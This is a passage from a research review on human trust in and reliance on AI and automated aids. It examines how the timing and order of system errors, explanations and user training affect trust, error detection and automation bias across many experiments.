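| Freel and colleagues | Trust | 13 images after a first-image error, none after a last-image error | Compared mild with severe | No measured decisions | Late, mainly when severe |
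| Mesters | Trust and reliance | Longer after an early error | Perhaps too small to notice | Could adjust each estimate | Late for trust, neither for reliance |

Kahr's results count against the simplest explanation, that early errors damage reliance while late errors damage trust. Kahr and colleagues asked about trust during the session and found that it fell after both early and late errors, though they judged the fall after a late error to be less drastic. Freel and colleagues measured trust only at the end and found it lower after late errors than after early ones. Because both studies measured trust, the difference between trust and reliance cannot explain their opposite results, but the time of measurement could.

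People who see the error early have had longer to recover from it by the end of a session. Researchers can avoid this difference by comparing the two groups immediately after the error, but then the late group knows the system much better. No design can remove both differences, because the number of cases a user has seen is always the number up to the error plus the number since.

The same user could therefore produce both results. A user might update like the Bayesian user at first but never give the newest output a weight of less than 15%, perhaps suspecting that the system may change. If the only error comes on the first of 14 outputs, this user's estimate of the system's accuracy falls by 0.17, from 0.50 to 0.33, then climbs to 0.93 by the end. If the error comes last, the estimate falls by 0.14, from 0.96 to 0.82, and the session ends before it can recover. A researcher would conclude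 that early errors are worse from the size of the drop, but that late errors are worse from the final estimate alone. The 15% is invented, so the example shows only that the findings are compatible.

### Ratings during and after the session

The most direct evidence on when to measure trust comes from *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2024), in which 53 people watched six videos of a robot arm collecting furniture parts for a worker. The robot succeeded in two videos, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. One group saw the failures first, another in the middle and a third at the end.

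After each video, participants rated on a seven-point scale how competently the robot had done that task. They then played a short memory game and rated the robot as a whole.

| Position of the failures | Average rating of the six videos | Rating of the robot's competence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Middle | 3.73 | 3.56 |
| Last | 3.61 | 2.18 |

The average ratings of the videos did not differ significantly between the groups, but the final rating was much lower when the robot had failed last. Scores on a separate trust scale followed the same pattern, averaging 3.68 when the robot failed first, 3.65 when it failed in the middle and 2.59 when it failed last. Failing first therefore lowered trust at the end no more than failing in the middle did.

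Luebbers and colleagues conclude that researchers can counteract the recency effect by collecting ratings at intervals and averaging them, but their data don't fully support this. The question after each video was about the task in that video, so the averages show that people judged the same six performances alike in any order, but not what they thought of the robot as the videos progressed. Someone could rate every video accurately and still trust the robot much less after watching it fail twice in a row.

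The memory game is the more informative part of the design. It came between the last failure and the final rating, and the recency effect persisted, so the low ratings were not just a reaction to something people had seen a moment before. A few minutes of doing something else did not raise the robot's ratings again, whereas a few successful videos apparently did in the other groups. However, the robot fully succeeded in only two of six tasks, so the study did not test a good system with an isolated fault.

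Late events do not always affect final ratings more than early ones, either. Luebbers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people watched a Frisbee player's skills in ascending or descending order. Early performances counted for more when people gave a single assessment at the end, but not when they assessed each skill in turn. That fits the belief-adjustment model, which predicts primacy when people give only one judgment at the end of a short series. Freel's participants also gave only one judgment, but late events, if anything, counted for more.

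Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, objected that a questionnaire given after a run hides changes in trust during it and is open to primacy and recency effects. According to Luebbers and colleagues, when the 2013 study asked for ratings at regular intervals, trust fell steeply after the robot became less reliable and recovered slowly. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012) varied when in the run reliability dropped and recorded when people switched out of the robot's autonomous mode. People were slightly more likely to switch when the drop came in the middle or late in the run, but the difference was too uncertain to count as evidence that late drops reduce reliance more.

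### How quickly people recover

If recovery explains the conflict, good performance after an error should restore trust within an experiment. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, found that trust can recover very quickly. They asked 326 people to bet two dollars either on a robot arm putting a plastic bottle in the bin or on a coin toss. Participants bet before each of three videos and made a similar forecast after the last. The first video showed a failure, a failure followed immediately by a success, or only a success, depending on the group. The other two videos showed successes to every group.

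The researchers scored each bet by the choice and the person's confidence in it, from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The score fell by an average of 3.40 points after the robot pushed the bottle instead of gripping it, and by 2.46 after it froze. After the later successes, participants again regarded the robot as reliable, whichever failure they had seen. If the robot recovered within the first video, the failure had no detectable effect on the next bet.

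The failure always came in the first video, so the study cannot show whether a late failure would have reduced trust more. It does show that an experiment can miss the effect of an early error if it measures trust only after several successes. Freel's participants saw 13 correct verdicts after an error on the first image, many more than Violette's participants needed to regain trust.

A second failure may slow recovery. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants were willing to give a robot another chance after one failure, and 63% after two. So a late error that is also a second error could do more harm simply because it is the second.

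People also recover from bad algorithmic advice when they have money at stake. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had 87 people in the United Kingdom act as the manager of a flood protection organisation. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast the water level of a river, saw an adviser's forecast, revised their own and then learned the true level. Each centimetre of error cost them tokens that counted towards a bonus. Everyone received the same advice, but 42 people read that it came from an algorithm and 45 that it came from a human expert. The advice was good in every round except the first, when following it cost 30% of the starting tokens.

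People did not turn against the algorithm faster than against the expert, although the account of Dietvorst and colleagues implies that they would. From the first round to the second, the weight of advice changed by about the same amount in both groups. From the second round to the tenth, it grew by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert (p < .10), or by 0.32 more after the researchers adjusted for people's initial expectations (p < .05). The estimate is imprecise because this analysis included only 76 people, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.6.

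Leffrang and colleagues' design made it easy for participants to rely on the adviser again after its bad forecast. Participants learned the true water level after every round and saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they had good reason to treat the bad forecast as an exception. The experiment had no group with a late error and none without an error. It shows that a costly first mistake need not put people off an algorithm for good, but it does not show whether a late mistake would have reduced reliance less.

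### Severity and control

The severity of the errors cannot by itself explain why the studies conflict. The errors in Kim and colleagues' experiments were substantial, and an early one did more harm than a late one, whereas severe errors in Freel's work did the most harm when they came last.

In *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018) also varied severity and timing together, using an interactive story about a household robot. In the groups that saw errors, the robot made three mistakes at the start of a series of ten tasks and three at the end. One group saw trivial mistakes first, such as bringing an orange instead of coffee, and severe ones last, such as leaving a pet hamster outside in the cold. Another group saw the severe mistakes first. Then a fire broke out in the kitchen, and participants decided whether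 to let the robot deal with it.

In a study of 154 people by Rossi and colleagues, more participants trusted a robot to deal with a fire when its severe mistakes had come last rather than first, but the difference was not statistically significant. They report only a possible tendency, although Freel and colleagues cite the study as finding that severe errors at the beginning had a significant impact on trust compared with those at the end. The robot also failed at six of ten tasks in the groups that saw severe mistakes, so the comparison does not show the effect of an isolated error.

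Whether an error counts as severe depends on what users notice. In Violette's study, the robot putting a reusable flask in the bin instead of the bottle was as much a failure as dropping the bottle would have been, but 42% of the people who saw it thought the robot had succeeded. Their bets barely changed. An experiment on timing can therefore fail to find an effect because participants did not recognize the error, a concern Mesters raises about the orange pixels.

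The amount of control users have is a more promising explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. Kim and colleagues found that timing stopped mattering when users had more say in how to use the predictions. The contrast between Dietvorst's and Logg's experiments suggests that people who can use part of the advice may just use slightly less of it after an early error. Mesters let people adjust their estimates freely and found no effect of timing on reliance, which fits this explanation. But Kahr's participants could also revise their answers after seeing the advice, and their reliance dropped significantly only after the early error. Perhaps a legal verdict leaves less room for partial adjustment than a percentage does. To find out, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change only how people can respond.

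### The number of errors

Judging how much an error's position matters also requires knowing how much a single error affects reliance. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, using an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram. The rules made it in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

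The average bid was 27 cents after one error in ten attempts, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids fell much less than the value of the tool, judging by its record. With a 50-cent reward, a 90% success rate is worth an average of 45 cents per attempt and a 50% rate is worth 25, so the value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by 6. The comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own instructions and may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. Still, if four extra errors in ten attempts lower bids by only 6 cents, moving a single error from the beginning to the end may have an effect too small for most of these experiments to detect.

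Anthis and colleagues also expected people to be put off more by errors on simple diagrams than by errors on complicated ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complicated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment produced evidence on the order of errors that has not been used. The tool's errors fell on either the simplest or the most complicated diagrams, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the diagrams in roughly ascending or descending order of difficulty. The errors therefore clustered near the start for some people and near the end for others. None of the registered hypotheses concerned the position of errors, but Anthis and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could compare the two orders. Any difference would probably be smaller than in ordinary use, because participants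 saw a summary of the tool's results, including its error rate, just before they bid.

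## Does it matter whether users see a system's strengths or weaknesses first?

Errors often come in runs, because a system that handles one kind of case badly will fail whenever those cases come up. A new user may therefore see mostly the system's strengths or mostly its weaknesses in the first hour. In some experiments, people who saw the weaknesses first trusted the system less and made fewer mistakes with it, but also underrated it. Larger and milder tests found small effects or none. The difference in results seems to depend partly on whether users can recognise the errors and whether they need the system's help to find the answer.

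### Entomologists and novices

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, recruited 116 people and analysed the results of 111. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects. The rest, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about it. Everyone reviewed the same 40 labelled photographs of insects and similar animals. An entomologist on the team had prepared the labels, 19 of them right and 21 wrong, but they were presented as the output of an image classifier. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others all the wrong ones. After every five photographs, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

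Order strongly affected the entomologists' trust but had no detectable effect on the novices'. Entomologists who saw the wrong labels first gave lower average ratings over the session than any of the other three groups. Those who saw the correct labels first trusted the classifier about as much as the novices did.

However, the session average exaggerates the effect of order. The Bayesian user from the earlier section, who only counts successes and failures, would end with an estimated accuracy of 0.48 in either order. But that user's eight estimates would average 0.75 with the correct labels first and 0.21 with the wrong ones first, because the early estimates reflect only the labels seen so far. An unbiased user would therefore also show a large gap in average trust.

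The change in trust is better evidence. Between the first rating and the last, the Bayesian user's estimate would fall by 0.38 if the errors came last and rise by 0.33 if they came first. The entomologists' trust also fell a long way when the errors came last, but it rose only slightly when they came first. Their written comments fit this pattern. Of the 28 who saw correct labels first, 21 wrote that their trust had declined. Of the 27 who saw wrong labels first, only 8 reported an increase, 11 wrote that they had never trusted the system, and 5 reported that their trust had fallen even though the labels had improved. One noticed the improvement but still distrusted the classifier because its earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous".

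At the end, participants also estimated the system's accuracy. Entomologists who saw the system's strengths first gave higher estimates than those who saw its weaknesses first, while novices overestimated the accuracy in either order. On a longer trust questionnaire, the effect of order fell just short of significance (p = .055), so the experiment is better evidence of a lasting effect on what entomologists believed about accuracy than on their trust. It did not measure reliance, since participants rated the labels and made no decisions of their own.

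### Why users have to notice the errors

An error can change a user's opinion of a system only if the user recognises it. Suppose an entomologist spots nine in ten of an insect classifier's wrong labels and a novice spots two in ten. During a run of wrong labels, the classifier seems right 10% of the time to the entomologist and 80% of the time to the novice. Moving that run from the end of the session to the beginning changes the entomologist's experience a lot and the novice's very little. Someone who spotted no errors would see no difference between the two orders.

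The figures in that example are invented, but the design made errors hard for novices to spot. Each photograph came with an explanation that highlighted the parts of the animal that supposedly led to the label. The entomologist had highlighted the parts she would have used herself, so even a wrong label came with a sensible-looking explanation. The instructions also advised participants to refer to the explanation if they did not recognise the animal.

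Nourani and colleagues accept that novices might also form first impressions if they could recognize the system's errors. Their experiment cannot settle this, because researchers cannot randomly assign expertise in entomology. The two groups also differed in their field of study, and computing students may trust a classifier more for reasons unrelated to insects. A firmer test would tell a randomly chosen group of novices which labels were wrong and see whether order then affected them.

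More recent work also suggests that expertise both helps people detect errors and makes them less likely to accept AI advice even when it is correct. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts on an art task with professionals on a dermatology task. Misleading advice lowered the non-experts' accuracy from 51% to 34% and the professionals' from 51% to 44%. The professionals kept more of their correct first answers when the advice was wrong (an RSR of 0.85 against 0.67), but they also accepted less correct advice when their first answer was wrong (a RAIR of 0.10 against 0.31). The two groups did different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that experts' scepticism is limited to wrong advice.

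### Strengths and weaknesses in a search tool

The clearest evidence that order changes how well people perform comes from *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021). The study used a working AI system rather than a simulated one. Its neural network recognised actions, objects and places in cooking videos. University students played inspectors checking whether a restaurant's staff had followed its rules, such as not using pineapples on more than three days a week. To check that rule, they could search for pineapples, and the tool would sort 30 videos into those that matched and those that did not. They could then watch any video themselves.

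Four of the rules involved things the system recognised reliably, such as carrots, and four involved things it often missed or mistook, such as pineapples. A ninth rule, always in the middle, was an attention check. Half the participants had a list that began with the rules that exposed the system's strengths, and the other half had one that began with the rules that exposed its weaknesses. The researchers gave about half of each group explanations of the search results. Of 116 recruits, 110 passed the attention check.

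People who saw the weaknesses first made significantly fewer mistakes when judging rules (F(1, 106) = 6.55, p < .05). Order accounted for about 6% of the variation in mistakes that the other factors left unexplained, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. But their *mental model*, or picture of what the system does well and badly, was worse in one respect. Their estimates of how accurately the system detected the things it was good at were too low compared with those of people who saw the strengths first (F(1, 106) = 6.24, p < .05). They were also less confident in those estimates.

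No such difference appeared for the things the tool was bad at. Nourani and colleagues suspect that many of these errors went unnoticed. When the tool wrongly listed a video as a match, participants could watch it and see that there was no pineapple. But they had to look through the list of supposed non-matches, which was usually longer, to discover that the tool had missed a pineapple. If many errors did go unnoticed, people who began with the weaknesses formed their first impressions from only some of the tool's failures.

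Seeing the strengths first made no significant difference in a second test of how well participants understood the system, in which they predicted whether the tool would match particular images to a search. Overall, they were right about 60% of the time, only a little better than guessing.

Nourani and colleagues attribute the extra mistakes made by participants who saw the system's strengths first to automation bias. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they report how many rules people judged wrongly, not how often people accepted a wrong search result. They also note that these participants reported using the explanations more. However, they seem to have analysed each person's ratings of three kinds of explanation as if they came from three different people, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. The number of searches per rule, which the software recorded,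 did not differ significantly with order.

Tiredness could also explain some of the result. The rules that exposed weaknesses were probably harder to check, and people who saw them last had already spent several minutes watching videos. Practice, however, would have helped those people. The experiment had no group that saw the two kinds of rule mixed together, so it can't show whether seeing strengths first increased mistakes, seeing weaknesses first reduced them, or both.

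Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, describe the same experiment and add a framework for how people's backgrounds and past experiences affect their use of AI. The later paper is therefore not a replication, and the finding still comes from 110 students.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) partly addresses this question with a test in which the quality of the AI's help dropped partway through. Performance fell sharply and then partly recovered, so people used to good help do adapt to worse help, but not immediately or fully. Even ideal users would be expected to do somewhat worse at first, because they would need to see a few bad suggestions before they could tell that anything had changed.

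### Did explanations remove the effect?

Explanations might help users judge an answer directly, instead of relying on an earlier impression of the system, by showing how the system reached it. In the cooking experiment, the explanations marked the video segments behind each result, listed the three combinations of action, object and place that the system ranked as most likely, and showed its confidence in each part.

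They did not detectably reduce people's mistakes or change how order affected those mistakes. But the four groups had only 26 to 29 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction in the order effect.

Without explanations, people who saw the tool's weaknesses first were less confident when predicting its output than people who saw its strengths first. With explanations, the weaknesses-first group became more confident, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. But their predictions were no better, averaging 59.9% correct with explanations and 60.1% without, so the explanations had made them overconfident.

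### Milder changes in accuracy

Even when users can recognise a system's errors, the order of those errors may not matter. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) used errors that almost anyone could see in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. Their simulated system drew boxes around human faces in 90 photographs, which participants reviewed in three rounds of 30. Some boxes surrounded things that weren't faces, and some faces had no box. The analysis covered 153 people, all of whom saw 18 errors. Over the three rounds, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for one group, fell from 90% to 80% to 70% for another, and stayed at 80% for a third.

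Participants noticed the trend. The group that saw the system improve rated the change almost two standard deviations more positively than the group that saw it decline. But the order had no significant effect on how much participants trusted the system at the end.

Whether participants corrected the errors mattered more. Half only marked each photograph as right or wrong. The other half also corrected the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, although it never did. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether it had improved, declined or stayed the same. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error takes more time and effort than agreeing with a correct answer, so people remember the errors better.

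The same researchers returned to this question in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). Because changes in accuracy had made no difference to trust, they kept accuracy at 80% throughout. The first experiment, with 107 people and the same photographs, separated the effect of correcting the boxes from the effect of believing that the system was learning, which the 2020 study had combined. The belief had no significant effect. The researchers still conclude that making corrections lowers trust, but the evidence is weaker than in 2020. Trust did not differ significantly between people who corrected the boxes and people who didn't, and the difference in estimated accuracy was borderline (p = .050). Two of the four groups also came from the 2020 study, so this was only partly a new test.

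More important for research on order, people in all the groups unexpectedly thought the face detector was less accurate in the third round than in the first, although its accuracy never changed. In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had most influenced each decision. Its accuracy was also a constant 80%, but people thought it was improving. They still thought so in the last experiment, which rotated the order of the groups of passages, so one particular order cannot explain the result.

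People can therefore think a system is getting better or worse even when its errors are spread evenly. This is another reason for experiments on order to include a group that sees a system with constant accuracy.

Honeycutt and colleagues think people lost faith in the face detector because its errors were obvious, whereas the choice of important words was open to opinion. But each passage had a correct subject, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed to recognise at least 75% of the classifier's errors. They also suggest that the highlighted words may have made the classifier's errors seem more understandable. The experiments differed in both respects, so they can't separate the two explanations.

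### A larger test of order

Pesenti and colleagues challenged the earlier findings in December 2025 with two experiments on 713 people in all. They were interested in explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct an AI model's explanations and developers use the corrections to improve the model. If early impressions made people's corrections worse, the method could teach the model the wrong things.

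Both experiments used photographs of faces, as Honeycutt's had, but the researchers blurred them heavily because they thought order might have little effect if the model's errors were very obvious. Participants had six seconds to confirm the model's box or move it.

In the first experiment, where the model's accuracy rose, fell or stayed constant within one session, the quality of people's corrections hardly varied. On average, their final boxes covered 76% of the face when the model improved, 76% when it declined and 75% when it stayed the same. People also rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically, at 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 out of 7.

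The exception was that people who saw most of the errors early agreed five percentage points less with wrong boxes on difficult photographs. On easy photographs, participants' boxes overlapped the model's wrong ones by 13% to 15% in every group. Pesenti and colleagues note that the effect was clearest for near misses, in which the model's box covered a quarter of the face.

This suggests that an order effect requires users to notice enough errors to form an impression of the model, and also to be unsure enough about some later cases for that impression to influence them. A user who can see a face plainly has no reason to consider how often the model has been right, but may rely on the model's record to decide whether to accept its box when the face is blurred. The novices in the insect experiment probably noticed too few errors, and Honeycutt's participants, who could see every face clearly,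 may have been too sure of their own answers. Only Pesenti's experiment compared clear and unclear cases among the same people, and it found the effect in just one combination of difficulty and correctness, so the idea still needs a direct test.

The results are also closer to those of the cooking experiment than the two papers' conclusions imply. The gap of five percentage points is roughly half a standard deviation across participants, about the same as the difference in mistakes in the cooking experiment. The direction was compatible too, since people who saw errors early were less inclined to follow the system when it was wrong. The main difference is that early errors went with better decisions in the cooking experiment, whereas Pesenti's participants did not correct the boxes noticeably better after an early run of errors. The reassurance from Pesenti and colleagues is well founded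 for people who want reliable corrections, but it is less relevant to users who have to decide whether to accept advice they cannot easily check.

### After an update

The second experiment tested whether impressions persist from one session to the next. The groups saw accuracies of 40%, 60% or 80% before a supposed update, and all saw 60% afterwards.

During the first session, the group people were in clearly affected how much they agreed with the model. Their boxes overlapped the model's by 42% in the least accurate group, 57% in the middle group and 70% in the most accurate. In the second session, agreement was almost the same in all three. Final ratings of the model did not differ significantly either, at 3.38, 3.43 and 3.34.

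A Bayesian user who ignored the update and continued the same tally would have finished with estimates of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. The ratings showed no such difference, which suggests that people either started afresh after the update or judged the model mainly on its latest session. Pesenti and colleagues prefer the first explanation and find it reassuring, provided that users know about the update.

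Two other findings make a complete reset less certain. Biswas and colleagues found carry-over between tasks, but their participants used a single assistant throughout and were not told of any update, which might explain the difference. In the 2026 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, telling people that the system was updating had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy, but the system's accuracy had not changed, so there was little for an update to reset. A direct test would repeat Pesenti's second experiment, telling half the participants about an update and giving the other half only a break.

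### Which differences could explain the results?

| Experiment | Who chose what users saw | Could users correct the output? | How visible the errors were | Accuracy from start to finish | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect labels, 2020 | Researchers | No | Clearer to entomologists than to novices | All right then all wrong, or the reverse | On entomologists' trust and accuracy estimates |
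| Face detector, 2020 | Researchers | Half could | Obvious | 70% to 90%, or the reverse | None detected on trust |
| Cooking videos, 2021 | Users, through their searches | No | False matches easier to spot than missed ones | Strong topics then weak ones, or the reverse | On mistakes and estimates of strengths |
| Blurred faces, one session, 2025 | Researchers | Yes | Varied with the photograph | 40% to 80%, or the reverse | On agreement with wrong boxes in difficult photographs |
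| Blurred faces, two sessions, 2025 | Researchers | Yes | Varied with the photograph | 40%, 60% or 80%, then 60% after an update | None on agreement |

Pesenti and colleagues object that participants in the cooking experiment chose what to inspect and could not correct the output. Only the second of these differences has been tested. Honeycutt's 2020 experiment tested three orders, each with and without corrections, and order had no detectable effect on trust in either case. This counts against the idea that being able to correct a system protects people from order effects. But it is weak evidence, since each group had about 25 people, and it concerns trust rather than behaviour.

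None of these experiments compared people who chose their own material with people who received it in a fixed sequence. Choice could matter if users who lose faith in a tool stop exploring it, which is known as the hot stove effect. The cooking experiment provides little evidence for this, since people searched about as often in both orders. Free choice also makes the experiment harder to interpret, because two people with the same list of rules could run different searches and see different errors. Nourani and colleagues accepted this drawback because an earlier version of the tool, with a more controlled task, had not revealed differences in users' mental models.

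The experiments also differed greatly in how heavily they concentrated the system's errors in one part of the session. Reversing the order moved 19 of the 21 wrong labels in the insect experiment from one half of the session to the other. It moved 8 of 16 wrong boxes in Pesenti's first experiment, and 6 of 18 errors from the first round to the last in Honeycutt's. If order matters at all, its effect should be weaker in the last two experiments. None of the experiments varied the concentration of errors while keeping the task the same, so it is unknown how much this difference contributed to the results. Outside the laboratory, few users will meet a system that is always right for 19 cases and then always wrong for 21.

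Another possible explanation is that the tasks differ in how much effort checking takes. In a face-detection task, users can find the right answer in the photograph in a few seconds. In the cooking experiment, checking a search thoroughly could mean watching many of the 30 videos. Users who think the tool is reliable can skip much of that work, so their impression of it may have more influence on what they do. Researchers could test this by keeping the same search results and varying only how long it takes to inspect a video.

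Honeycutt and colleagues also relied on ratings, so they might have missed a change in behaviour. In Pesenti's first experiment, the order changed how closely people followed some of the model's wrong boxes but didn't change their ratings of the model. Honeycutt's study might have found a similar effect if it had also measured how often people accepted wrong output on unclear photographs.

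## What does training do to reliance, and does the order of its examples matter?

People who learn about a system by using it see its strengths and weaknesses in whatever order they come up, but an instructor can choose the order. Training can teach people how to do the task themselves, where the system goes wrong, or how good their own judgment is. In the experiments so far, the clearest gains came when people practised with the same kind of fault they later faced. The main experiment on the order of training examples found no significant difference between showing a system's strengths first and its weaknesses first.

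### Practising with a system that fails

Telling people that a system can fail has much less effect than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to look after the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended what to do. All the students heard during training that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them it did fail, and gave no alarm for two of the ten practice faults.

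In the session that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the problem before it became critical, compared with 18% of those who had encountered silent faults in training. When the aid missed another fault, the figures were similar, at 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one missed fault what the others had learned in training. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap at the first missed fault is too large to attribute to chance.

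The training did not make students more careful about the aid's diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with little difference between the groups. Students who had met silent faults looked at the instruments more often while everything seemed normal (19 times a minute against 14), but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly.

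A companion study from the same Berlin laboratory, also published in 2008 with 24 participants, put wrong diagnoses into the training instead. According to Bahner and colleagues, the pattern of results was reversed, with people checking diagnoses more thoroughly but not watching the instruments more closely between alarms. Even so, five participants (about 21%) later followed a wrong diagnosis, too few to show whether the training prevented such errors as well as encouraging checks.

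Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, provided better evidence on the errors themselves. They used the same simulation with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the main session. It then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row before making a mistake at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed this final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail (4.5%).

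The early failure lowered trust sharply. In the longer sessions, trust recovered as correct diagnoses followed, but it never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. Checking did not return to the other group's level in the same way. Students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, against 92.0% for the others. In the experiments on early and late errors, a fall in reliance after an early mistake often looked like a loss. Here the students' added wariness was useful, because they kept using the aid but checked it more.

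It is less certain how long the protection lasts. After five correct diagnoses, six of the 22 students with no experience of failure followed the wrong advice, and none of the 22 with such experience did. After twenty correct diagnoses, the numbers were three and two. Careful checking did persist, as Manzey and colleagues emphasise, but the difference in errors had almost disappeared in the longer sessions. There were too few errors to tell whether the benefit had faded or the numbers had varied by chance. The experiment also compared an early failure only with no failure, so it does not show whether a failure late in training would have worked as well.

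More checking is also not always enough. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of the five could not report them correctly. Training that teaches people to carry out checks, but not to take in the results, would not help these students.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Whether these results contradict it depends mostly on whether "prevent" means reduce or eliminate. Experiencing failures made students check more and make fewer errors, but they still made some, and the training worked only for the kind of failure they had experienced.

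### Learning one's own limits

People can know a system's faults and still reject its good advice because they think they can do better. The *Dunning-Kruger effect* is the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they did. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested whether a tutorial could correct such misjudgments and so improve reliance.

The 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's advice and answered again. They did this for two sets of six questions, and the AI was designed to be right on four of each six. After each set, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct. Between the sets, all participants answered the same four additional questions. Half received them as a tutorial, which showed the correct answer and, if they had answered incorrectly, explained why their choice was wrong. The other half got no feedback.

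In the first set, people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% among people who judged their score correctly. The researchers conclude that overrating oneself leads to under-reliance. That may be true, but rejecting the advice could also have caused the overestimates. The AI was right more often than the participants, so people who rejected its advice tended to score lower, and a lower score can make the same self-estimate an overestimate.

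Self-assessment improved after the tutorial. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But reliance and accuracy on the second set did not differ significantly between people who took the tutorial and those who didn't, and trust in the AI hardly changed.

The researchers suspect that the tutorial helped some people and harmed others. They split the 87 by the direction of their first misjudgment:

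| First estimate of own score | People | Accuracy, before and after | RAIR, before and after | RSR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 50 | 0.46 to 0.51 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.52 |
| Too low | 37 | 0.73 to 0.55 | 0.68 to 0.45 | 0.72 to 0.30 |

Only the losses for people who had underrated themselves met the study's threshold for significance, not the gains for those who had overrated themselves. The researchers suggest the losses may have occurred because these participants became overconfident after learning that they were better than they thought, or because the AI's mistakes during the tutorial put them off.

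Regression to the mean, rather than the tutorial, could account for much of the table. With only six questions, luck can change a score a lot. People who do unusually well by luck are more likely to have underestimated their score, and people who do badly by luck are more likely to have overestimated it. On the next six questions their luck evens out, and both groups move back towards the average even without a tutorial. This fits the figures well, because average accuracy across the whole experiment was 57%, and the two groups started far from it on either side and ended close to it.

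If the people who underrated themselves were at all better than the rest, they should have stayed somewhat above average, but they ended slightly below it. Luck may therefore not explain everything, and the tutorial may have done them some harm. Measuring that harm would require a comparison with people who also underrated themselves but had no tutorial. The RSR figures need particular caution because each set contained only two wrong recommendations, so each person's score rested on at most two decisions.

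### Training people to use chatbots

Those experiments used simulated aids or older models with narrow tasks. A chatbot can fail in many more ways, and its answer depends partly on what the user asks. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The workshop explained how chatbots produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. The pupils then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer, and revising the prompt or asking again.

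Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, in most cases GPT-4o mini, a now outdated OpenAI model. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Those who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, against 66.7% for those who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9% for the others. They were also better at telling good answers from poor ones, and their final answers scored modestly higher.

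This result is encouraging, particularly because pupils had not practised the science problems in the workshop. They applied a general habit to a new task, whereas the Berlin students did not even extend their caution from one function of an aid to another. One reason may be that the workshop taught pupils a routine for checking any answer rather than a particular fault to look for.

The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. If the absentees were less diligent, the remaining 76 would have looked better than the 40 controls even if the workshop had no effect. Some of the effect may also be general wariness, since workshop pupils accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts too, and the workshop's effects on good and incomplete prompts did not differ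 significantly. A test after two days also doesn't show whether the habit lasts.

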